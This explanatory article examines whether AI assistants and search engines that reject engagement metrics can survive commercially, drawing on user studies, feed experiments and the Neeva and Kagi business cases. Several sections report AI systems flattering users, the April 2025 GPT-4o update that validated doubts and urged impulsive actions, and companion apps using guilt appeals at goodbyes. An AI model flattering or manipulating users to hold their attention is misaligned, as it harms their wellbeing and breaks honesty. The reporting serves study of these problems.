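# Can safety-motivated AI products that refuse engagement metrics survive commercially?

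## What does it mean for a product to refuse engagement metrics?

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product, for example by time spent, messages sent or daily users, and the product's makers treat it as a sign of success. Most consumer internet companies use these metrics to guide their decisions, because advertisers pay for attention and investors in young companies look for growth. Over the past fifteen years or so, a few companies, nonprofits and cooperatives have publicly declined to do so, including some that ran social networks or search engines. More recently the question has come up for AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Motives differ, but safety is a prominent one for AI assistants, because a chatbot that its developers tune to hold attention may end up flattering people or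 encouraging them to rely on it more than is good for them.

### How a metric shapes a product

The most familiar engagement metric is daily active users, the number of different people who use a product on a given day. Weekly and monthly active users count the people who use it over a week or a month. Dividing the daily figure by the monthly one gives a rough measure of habit. A product with 10 million monthly users and 5 million daily ones has a ratio of 0.5, so its average user opens it on half the days of the month. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set period. If 100 people open an app for the first time on a Monday and 30 open it again the following Monday, its one-week retention is 30 percent.

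None of these figures directly measures whether the product helped anyone. The 2025 essay *AI metrics* points out that retention can improve while a product shrinks, because the remaining users may be more loyal. It also says that Google tuned its search engine for response time and tried to get people off the site quickly, when everyone else thought a quick exit was bad. A company can therefore refuse engagement metrics and still measure its product. Google measured a great deal, and for some purposes it counted a short visit as a good one.

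Metrics change products mainly through A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare what they do. Suppose a team tests two chatbot replies to a user's goodbye, one a plain farewell and the other a question. If the team scores the test by messages sent, the question will probably win and the team will ship it. A few hundred small decisions like this can produce a clingy chatbot even if nobody on the team wants one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. Five of the six responded to goodbyes with guilt appeals or similar tactics. These tactics significantly raised engagement, so a test scored on engagement would have kept them, whatever their origin.

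In an AI assistant, the metric can also shape what the model says. Developers finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a reward signal scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If part of the reward comes from users' approval, the model learns to produce what users approve of. The predictable side effect is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when that is not warranted. Some developers have explicitly optimized for engagement metrics. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users.

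The best-documented accident happened at OpenAI in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It now believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw the update, having found that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Because the training and the A/B test both relied on user approval, the test was a poor check on that mistake.

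In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call for at least one opt-in mode built around users' long-term well-being. They describe the difficulty of rewarding something better than ratings as a credit assignment problem. A person who asks a chatbot about a marriage or a career finds out months later whether the advice was any good, and the company seldom hears about it. Ratings arrive immediately and in large numbers, so training drifts toward them.

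### Four different refusals

Companies that renounce "engagement" have renounced quite different things, and their announcements tend to run them together.

- Refusing advertising means taking no money from advertisers, as Anthropic has pledged for Claude.
- Refusing time spent as a goal means that a longer session does not count as a success. OpenAI adopted this position for ChatGPT in August 2025.
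- Refusing to train on momentary approval means not rewarding a model for answers that merely please on the spot. Clean examples are scarce; OpenAI went part of the way when it changed its use of feedback after the April 2025 episode.
- Refusing growth targets means accepting that the product may stay small. Cohost, a social network that its small staff ran without venture capital (investment in young companies in exchange for shares), came near to this.

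A company can make one of these refusals without the others. Ello, a social network of the 2010s, promised to carry no ads but took venture capital, whose investors expect a company to grow so that it can be sold or listed on the stock market. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced tests of ads but stated among its advertising principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

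Whether that combination is stable is disputed. The blogger Reece (2026), who quotes the principle, doubts it, arguing that once a company earns money from ads, it is hard not to optimize for more of them. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* similarly argues that ads create an incentive to maximize how much time people spend and how often they return. On this view, refusing ads protects the other refusals. That protection is only partial, because a company funded by subscriptions still needs its customers to renew, and as Anderson and colleagues note, retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued interaction even where less of it would be better for the user. A developer that sells subscriptions can also still train on thumbs-up ratings.

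A company can also set aside time spent as a metric and still track retention. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) sets aside time and clicks but says that the company still watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that the product is useful. A return visit can equally be a sign of usefulness or of dependence, and the two look alike in a usage log.

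### What heavy use does to people

The safety motive depends on the empirical claim that more use of a chatbot can leave some people worse off. OpenAI began to study this after it introduced a humanlike voice mode in May 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that early testers told the voice "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. A group of OpenAI's safety researchers ran two parallel studies with the MIT Media Lab.

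In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) collected 4,076 survey responses and ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million real-world conversations to find emotional cues such as pet names or requests for support. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", people who had ranked among the thousand heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. The two groups' survey answers differed only slightly, but power users triggered some of the classifiers more than twice as often. Even among power users, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never, while a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

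The other study was a 28-day randomized trial, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of daily conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic the participant chose). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

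Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Those who used it more finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, after adjustment for their starting levels. These associations were modest, with regression coefficients on daily use of 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5). More surprisingly, people given the engaging voice talked for longer than the text group, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, but showed less dependence for a given amount of use. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the voice itself increased use and holding time constant therefore undoes some of the randomization. Still, it counts against the simple idea that a warm manner is what causes the harm.

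The trial cannot establish that heavy use caused the loneliness, because Fang and colleagues randomized the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long they talked. Someone who lost a partner in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, without either change causing the other. There is also slight evidence that isolation leads to more use. Phang and colleagues found that people with less social contact at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small fall in average loneliness over the month might have been due to ChatGPT or the time of year.

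In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activations to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking", with humor, simulated emotion and claims of a personal life. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 to have a single conversation. At first the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagingness on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the lead had fallen to 4. Over the same month, the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder to say goodbye and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, with no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking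 version instead of a cold one, the researchers would expect one more to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

These results bear on two of the refusals directly. Ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later on, so a developer who trains on them is aiming at something that fades. And if wanting can grow as liking declines, a healthy retention figure does not prove that users are content. (The participants had to come back each weekday anyway, so the evidence here is their stated intentions and feelings, and not any free choice to return.)

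In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the sites in their browsers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and reported seeing more people. The difference was still there two weeks after the break ended. General emotional state did not change. More than four-fifths of the participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some described asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT.

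This is the best causal evidence so far that ordinary use of an assistant adds to loneliness, though the effect is small, participants knew which group they were in, and more of the one-day group dropped out. It also counts against using minutes as the measure of harm. The time people had been spending on ChatGPT each day made no difference to how much the break helped them, but those who had held an account for longer benefited more. A company could therefore shorten its sessions without reducing this effect.

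Evidence on companion apps is mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot over one week, although loneliness also declined in the control condition. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. That study is observational, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Companion apps could relieve loneliness after a conversation and still harm users over a year.

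Safety researchers worry most about the small group of users at greatest risk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, found markers of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have some 300,000 such conversations daily. A/B tests compare averages, which barely change when the harm falls on so few people. Restraint to protect them therefore visibly reduces use, while its benefits don't appear on the usual dashboard. OpenAI's researchers faced a version of this problem. After the 2025 studies, they proposed nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the trial too small and loosely designed, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and the idea went unused for months.

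### Two outcomes to follow

When a company refuses engagement metrics, its product and its promise can survive separately. The product survives if people can still use it. The promise is the company's public commitment not to pursue some engagement or growth metric, or not to depend on advertising, and it survives if the company or a later owner still keeps it. A company short of money can save its product by selling the ads it had sworn off, or it can keep its promise until it has to close. A buyer can keep an app running for years without considering itself bound by the founders' promise.

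It is usually public whether a product survived, but harder to check whether the company kept its promise, especially if the promise concerned time spent or momentary approval rather than ads. Anyone can see an ad, but outsiders cannot see which figures a product team reviews each week or which ratings go into training. Evidence about those practices comes mostly from company disclosures and what employees tell reporters. The exact wording of the promise also matters, because a company that gave up only time spent as a goal can start selling ads without breaking its promise.

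## How much use does a product lose when it stops chasing engagement?

How long a company keeps a promise not to chase engagement probably depends on how much use it loses by keeping it. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, people spent between 3 and 20 percent less time there, depending on the test, when something close to chronological order replaced engagement-based ranking. The experiments on AI assistants are newer and smaller. They mostly record which chatbot people say they would go back to, so the loss in actual use still has to be inferred.

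### Do people go back to a chatbot that flatters them?

Most experiments on assistants test one kind of restraint, declining to flatter. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how much ordinary models flatter. They gave requests for personal advice to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and compared the replies with human advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

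Three experiments with 2,405 American participants followed. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The model had standing instructions to treat the person's conduct as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified, according to the October preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

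People who had talked with the flattering version were about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. They rated the quality of its answers about 9 percent higher, and they trusted its competence 8 percent more and its integrity 9 percent more. They also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of roughly 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

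That 13 percent is the closest estimate of how much use a product loses by declining to flatter, and it is probably too high for most purposes. The experiment compared a flattering chatbot with one that sided against the user, which few companies would want to sell. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, and they report that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also gave up nothing by saying "I would use this again" after one conversation. Still, the effect was in the same direction in OpenAI's own A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which users liked.

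*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the missing neutral version and followed people for longer. In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The sycophantic version agreed with people, the neutral one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned their reasoning. Participants with a chatbot were asked to hold 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

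Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic version more helpful and more understanding than the other two, and felt better after using it. Their sense of being understood also grew over time, and it grew faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, relationship-seeking chatbots lost most of their lead in engagingness within a month. The appeal of agreement may last longer than that of simulated affection, though the questions in the two trials also differed.

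The sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. A company would see that as demand, but the same people were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

About 16 percent of the people with a chatbot did not finish all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between the versions. This is only weak evidence that a company could stop flattering users without losing them, because the researchers paid participants, with a $10 bonus for completing the course. People may well finish a paid study with a chatbot that they would never open on their own.

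In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had three exchanges with each of the three versions, unlabeled and in random order, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some of the others chose the challenging version, so a company that sold only a neutral assistant would not be offering well over half of such users their first choice. The experiment did not measure how many of them would leave, and three exchanges are too few to show whether people tire of hearing agreement.

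Some people tire of flattery from AI assistants. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Many users complained that praise at the start of an answer wasted their time, and some wrote prompts to suppress it. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and valued it. Forum users are not typical customers, but the split suggests that an assistant that stops flattering will please some people and lose others, a difference that an average rating would hide.

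### What happens when a feed drops engagement ranking?

Social networks have more reliable data because they can observe millions of users. A typical feed algorithm predicts how likely a user is to click on, like or comment on each post. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and ranks the posts by the total. The crudest way to stop chasing engagement is to drop the predictions and show posts in order of date.

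*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a group of 18 people, most of them from large platforms. Several platforms kept some of their users on chronological feeds for long periods. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and came back less often, and the difference lasted for months or years. Publicly reported figures vary widely. In a 2018 test at Facebook, time spent had fallen by 3 percent after 10 days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, chronological feeds reduced time spent by an average of 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day.

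These losses came from removing nearly the whole algorithm, including the parts that limit junk. In the 2020 experiments, the share of untrustworthy material that people saw rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. People may have spent less time partly because the feed got worse, so a chronological feed is a poor test of how much use a product loses when it stops chasing engagement.

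People also did not necessarily want what the engagement algorithm showed them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about the ten posts the algorithm would have shown them first and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed, all in random order. The posts the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and readers did not prefer the political posts it picked.

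The researchers also re-sorted the collected posts by how much each reader said they valued them. That version had less anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts they already agreed with. The study did not measure use. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increased time spent, so at least some of the extra time probably went to posts people did not especially want.

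Hiding toxic posts can also reduce use. In a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and co-authors, a browser extension hid them from randomly chosen users, who then spent less time on the sites.

Facebook tried something milder in 2018, when it reweighted its feed toward what it called meaningful social interactions. Its internal tests found tiny benefits. Cunningham and colleagues report that the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new feed and a group that had gone without it for six months. The new target still counted interactions, so Facebook had replaced one engagement metric with another.

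### Short-run losses and long-run gains

Most A/B tests end within a few weeks, and the cost of restraint can look different after that. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Among the public results they collected are these:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
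| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only the notifications it considered relevant | Time spent fell | Time spent above the comparison group's after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
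| Bing deliberately returned less relevant search results | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |
| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users still up 2.5% |

YouTube lost some use when it cut back on sensational videos, as did Facebook when it cut back on notifications, but both later gained more than they had lost. When Facebook loosened its quality standards, the reverse happened. The Bing result is perhaps the most instructive. When the search engine got worse, users searched more for a while, so a team that scored the test by searches per person would have counted the damage as a gain. At Pinterest, however, the effect of badges shrank but did not disappear, so a company that gave them up would have to accept fewer daily users.

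Such recoveries are not the norm. Sigerson and colleagues report that most participants considered reversals rare and thought the published literature exaggerates them because they make better stories. Across 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week and two-month results would have led the company to the same decision 95 percent of the time. Reversals occur mostly with changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games, and pricing.

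Sometimes a product loses no use, even at first, when it does less to draw people in. Instagram used to pick notifications by how likely people were to click on them. It then switched to sending those that would most change what people did. This meant sending far fewer, and Meta (2022) saw no decline in engagement. Many of the dropped notifications had presumably gone to people who would have opened the app anyway.

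In all the favorable cases, the company still wanted people to come back and judged the change partly by whether they did. The results are good evidence that a company can ignore short-term clicks without shrinking. They are much weaker evidence that it can also refuse growth targets, because it may then have to reject changes like Pinterest's badges that increase use in the long run.

### How more use can mean less benefit

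*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a mathematical model of why people might spend time on things they do not want. It treats each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "System 1" that reacts only to the item in front of it and a thoughtful "System 2" that looks ahead. The model takes System 2's interests to be the user's real ones.

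The user sees one item after another. Each item gives system 2 an average benefit of *v* until system 2 is satiated, which happens with probability 1 − *q* after each item. Later items give it no benefit. Viewing any item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. With probability *p*, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves straight on to the next one without making a decision. Otherwise, system 2 decides, and the user leaves if system 2 is satiated.

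As long as a visit is worth making at all, the user sees on average 1/(1 − *q*) items that have some value, and then *p*/(1 − *p*) more on impulse alone. So:

- Items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Net benefit = *v*/(1 − *q*) − *W* × items per session

Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and compare four designs for the same product.

| Design | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
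|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More useful | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Most compulsive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 if the user comes | −4 |

Sessions with the more compulsive design are 50 percent longer than with the restrained one but provide only a quarter of the benefit. The more useful design produces sessions exactly as long as the compulsive one's, with seven times the benefit, so someone looking only at session length would rate those two designs equally.

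Once *p* passes five-sixths in this example, the design is so compulsive that system 2 can see a visit would leave it worse off, and the user stops coming. A team that raised *p* in small steps would see sessions get longer and longer, and then lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey".

The example also shows why the cost of restraint depends on how a company earns its money. If the company goes back from the more compulsive design to the restrained one, people see a third fewer items, and a company that shows an ad beside every item loses a third of its ad slots. A company that charges a flat subscription loses no revenue directly, and its customers have more reason to renew.

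The model's weak point is its assumption that system 2 knows exactly how much system 1 will overuse the product. Real people often underestimate their own habits, so they could keep returning to a product that leaves them worse off, and the company would never see the sudden exit that should warn it. None of this requires bad motives. The platform in the model tries only to make its users happy, but it wrongly assumes that whatever they do is what they want.

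### Does dropping the metric stop the behavior?

A company that stops rewarding engagement may not get a different product, although the argument so far has assumed it will. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) proves, within a simple economic model, that an assistant can become sycophantic even when it isn't rewarded for agreeing.

In the model, a user asks about a subject on which she already has an opinion. The company has advertised its AI as reliable, perhaps citing mathematics scores, but the AI may be less reliable on her subject. She cannot observe its reliability directly, so she judges it by the answer, which she sometimes checks against the truth. The company chooses in advance a rule for turning the AI's own estimate into an answer, and it picks the rule that makes the AI most closely resemble the reliable one it advertised.

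At first, the company has its AI exaggerate its disagreement with the user rather than flatter her. A reliable AI has strong evidence, so its answers often differ sharply from what the user thought. A less reliable AI has weaker evidence, so its honest estimates stay closer to her opinion, and it has to exaggerate the difference to pass for a reliable one. Suppose she expects a figure of 100 and the AI's honest estimate is 110. With the parameters of Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, the best rule makes the AI answer about 118 if she never checks and about 112 if she checks a random quarter of all answers.

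The AI flatters the user when her decision to check depends on its answer. People often accept what they expected to hear and look up what surprises them. Checks hurt the less reliable AI because its answers tend to be farther from the truth, so answers near the user's opinion are safer for it to give. If surprising answers attract enough extra checking, the AI does best by shifting some answers toward that opinion. In the numerical example, the chance of a check rises from zero toward one in four as answers become more surprising, and the AI shifts about 85 percent of its estimates toward the user's view. Cheng and Reshidi also show that no pattern of checking makes plain honesty the AI's best strategy.

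This result is about incentives and does not show that any company has behaved this way. The company in the model still wants to keep its users, so it tries to look reliable, because users abandon an assistant once they are convinced that it falls short of its advertising. The proof therefore doesn't cover a company with no interest in keeping users. It does apply to a company that sells subscriptions, carries no ads and never trains on thumbs-up ratings, since that company still needs to look reliable. Cheng and Reshidi find that the flattery fades as the AI's real reliability on a subject approaches the advertised level. Better performance on weak subjects would therefore reduce flattery, and more modest advertising presumably would too.

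Language models tend to agree with users even without being told to, so Ibrahim and colleagues could not build their neutral chatbot just by leaving out the instruction to agree. They had to run each reply through the model a second time to remove the validation.

A company can also add a restraint to a system that still learns from engagement. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to sleep by boosting, between 1 and 5 a.m., short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. In the week of the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher, and overall use 2.18 percent higher, among users randomly chosen to get the boost than among users who did not get it. The effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The most likely explanation is that some viewers enjoyed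 celebrity videos more than the recommendation system had predicted, and the system, which still learned from engagement, showed them more.

### From feeds to assistants

The losses from chronological feeds don't predict how much use an assistant would lose. A feed selects from many posts that users didn't request, so removing the ranking removes much of the product. An assistant answers requests, and it can do that just as well if the company doesn't measure time spent. But people also stay on a social network because their friends are there, and nothing comparable keeps them with a chatbot, so a customer who misses being flattered can switch to a rival in an afternoon.

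The delayed effects of quality are more likely to carry over to AI assistants. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that changes to a chatbot's model or instructions may pose a similar problem to changes to a ranking. Bing is the closest comparison, since people use both search engines and assistants to get something done. An assistant that takes six exchanges to do a two-exchange task could score well on messages sent for some time before people gave up on it. It is harder to say whether flattery would lose its appeal. That appeal held up for three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but YouTube's reversal took up to three months and Facebook's took a year or more.

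Kleinberg and colleagues' model fits long personal conversations with an assistant much better than it fits quick tasks. In a long personal conversation, each reply can prompt another. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula leaves when the formula works, so there is little use for impulse to prolong. The closest equivalent to the next video in a feed is an offer to do something more at the end of an answer. Some of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied saw such offers as attempts to keep them talking.

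Anderson and colleagues propose a compromise, an optional mode built around long-term well-being. Such a mode would probably reduce use very little, because hardly anyone would switch it on. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72 percent of people chose to hide the number of likes when they had to turn that setting on themselves, but 35 percent left it on when it was the default.

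The sycophancy experiments concern assistants directly but cover only a narrow part of what people use them for. Participants discussed personal conflicts and dilemmas, and Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately chose situations in which the person had done, or was considering, something that might be unwise. By contrast, most of the regular ChatGPT users in Zhao and colleagues' trial wanted practical help. Praise does little to help a programmer fix failing code. A general assistant should therefore lose less use by declining to flatter than a companion app would, because affirmation is much of what people want from a companion app.

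## Will enough people pay for search or an assistant without advertising?

A search engine or assistant that carries no ads can afford to lose some use as long as enough people pay for it. How many it needs depends on its costs. Suppose that *N* people use the product, that a share *s* of them (the paying share) pay a monthly price *p*, that serving the average user costs *c* a month, and that the company has fixed costs of *F* a month, mostly salaries. It breaks even when:

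*N* × (*s* × *p* − *c*) ≥ *F*

The part in parentheses is the average user's contribution to fixed costs, including users who pay nothing. If it is positive, the company breaks even once it has enough users; if it is negative, adding users increases the loss. The table below assumes a price of $10 and fixed costs of $500,000 a month.

| Product | Paying share | Cost per user | Contribution per user | Users needed |
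|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers only, heavy use | 100% | $8.75 | $1.25 | 400,000 |
| Subscribers only, moderate use | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 100,000 |
| Free version, very cheap to serve | 5% | $0.25 | $0.25 | 2 million |
| Free version, slightly dearer to serve | 5% | $0.60 | −$0.10 | No number is enough |

The last two products differ by 35 cents per user. A free version attracts people who would never have started with a paid one, but it leaves the company very little room for error on costs.

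### Renewals bring in money and hours cost it

The $8.75 in the first row is based on figures from Kagi, a small search engine funded by subscriptions. In its first months, Kagi charged $10 a month for unlimited searches. In March 2023 it disclosed that each search cost it 1.25 cents and that its average customer made 700 a month. At that cost per search, Kagi had nothing left from the monthly fee of a customer who made 800 searches, and would have had $8.75 left from one who made 100, which it thought typical of internet users in general.

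Suppose an extra hour of use means 40 more searches. Under a flat subscription, that hour costs the company 50 cents and brings in nothing, while one more monthly renewal brings in $10. The company has no reason to lengthen a session and some reason to shorten it. The same argument appears on the Nebraska Attorney General's website, in a description of a feature of Neeva, another subscription search engine. According to that description, whether people stayed for a minute or an hour should not depend on what advertisers need.

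Kagi still wants people to come back, because people cancel subscriptions they no longer use. In *Die Aboverlängerung für Kagi steht an*, the German blogger alexolma (2026) describes facing a renewal after cutting back from a steady 600 searches a month to about 10 a day, partly because of AI assistants. The blogger writes that Kagi felt less valuable, though it had not become worse. At the 2023 cost per search, the drop in searches made this customer $3.75 a month more profitable for Kagi, but also more likely to cancel.

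Forgotten subscriptions are the most profitable kind, but Kagi has given up the income from them. Since February 2025, it has credited subscribers for any month in which they make no searches, as its *Use it or keep it* announced. Kagi therefore earns $10 from a subscriber's first search of the month and loses a little money on each later one.

Selling subscriptions removes a company's motive to prolong use among paying customers, but a free version with a usage limit can preserve some of that motive among people who might subscribe. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets free users send ChatGPT's default model 10 messages every five hours before moving them to a weaker one. One woman in the story, who now pays for both ChatGPT and Claude, recalled running out of messages in the middle of a task. If people subscribe because they hit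 the limit, the company gains when free users send enough messages to reach it.

### Neeva could find payers but not users

Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former senior vice president of Google's ads business, founded Neeva in 2019 with Vivek Raghunathan, who had also worked at Google. Ramaswamy believed the pursuit of ad revenue had damaged Google's results. According to Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine*, Neeva opened to Americans in June 2021 at $4.95 a month and promised no ads or tracking. It had venture capital funding, and the investment firm Greylock had a seat on its board.

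Neeva added a free plan in 2022. It hoped that about 5 percent of free users would go on to pay, according to ArnoldIT's *How about That Subscription Web Search Model?* (2022), which draws on a report in The Next Web. At $4.95 a month, that would bring in about 25 cents a month per user. MediaPost reported that Neeva later planned to let people search up to 60 times a month without an account. If its average user had made 60 searches a month, Neeva would have had to keep the cost of each one to about 0.4 cents, a third of what Kagi was paying in 2023, for subscriptions to cover the cost of the searches alone.

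Neeva also had to pay about fifty employees, and $500,000 a month would have been a modest budget for their salaries. Even if searches had cost nothing, it would have needed some 100,000 subscribers to cover that.

Neeva closed its search engine on June 2, 2023. In a closing statement quoted by Gruber (2023), the founders wrote that getting people to try a new search engine had been harder than persuading them to pay. They blamed this on the effort of changing a browser's default search engine and on how many people did not know the difference between a search engine and a browser. The early figures fit this account, since a third of those who took a free trial had subscribed. But people who seek out a trial of a paid search engine are unusually interested in one, so that share is weak evidence of what the public would pay for. It is better evidence that Neeva's main problem was *N*, the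 number of users.

Ramaswamy also cited the funding environment and the company's ability to keep growing quickly. According to gHacks' *Neeva shuts down its search engine to focus on AI products*, Neeva no longer saw a path to a sustainable business in consumer search. Neeva kept its promise until the search engine closed, and it refunded subscribers for their remaining time. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis to businesses, bought the company soon afterward.

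### Kagi survives by staying small

Kagi sells nearly the same product Neeva did, at twice the price, and is still running. Vladimir Prelovac founded it in 2018 and put in about $3 million. According to Kagi's *About* page, it raised $670,000 from its users in 2023 and $1.88 million in 2024, which gave it 93 investors who were also customers. It has taken no venture capital. In early 2024 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests.

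Kagi's subscriptions did not cover its costs at first. Kagi told a customer early on that $10 a month paid only for the searches and that the founder was paying all the salaries himself. By March 2023 it was losing money on most accounts. It limited the $10 plan to 700 searches a month (1,000 for existing customers) and charged $25 for unlimited use. This broke an assurance it had given six months earlier that existing subscribers could keep their old terms. Later that year Kagi restored unlimited searches to the $10 plan because it had found cheaper sources of results and made its own systems more efficient.

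In June 2024 Kagi announced that it had become profitable, without giving a figure, and predicted that at its current rate of growth it would have a million paying users within 36 months. It is still far from that number. Kagi had 20,000 paying members in January 2024 and 50,000 in June 2025, according to its third-birthday status update, and it claimed more than 75,000 on its home page in November 2026. It gained about 30,000 members in the first of those 17-month periods and at least 25,000 in the second, so it has been adding members at a steady rate.

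At $10 a month each, 75,000 members would bring in about $9 million a year before the cost of searches. That can support a company of a few dozen people (Kagi had 45 in May 2025), but not much more. An investor who needed a large return would probably consider Kagi a failure, but its investors are mostly people who wanted to keep using it.

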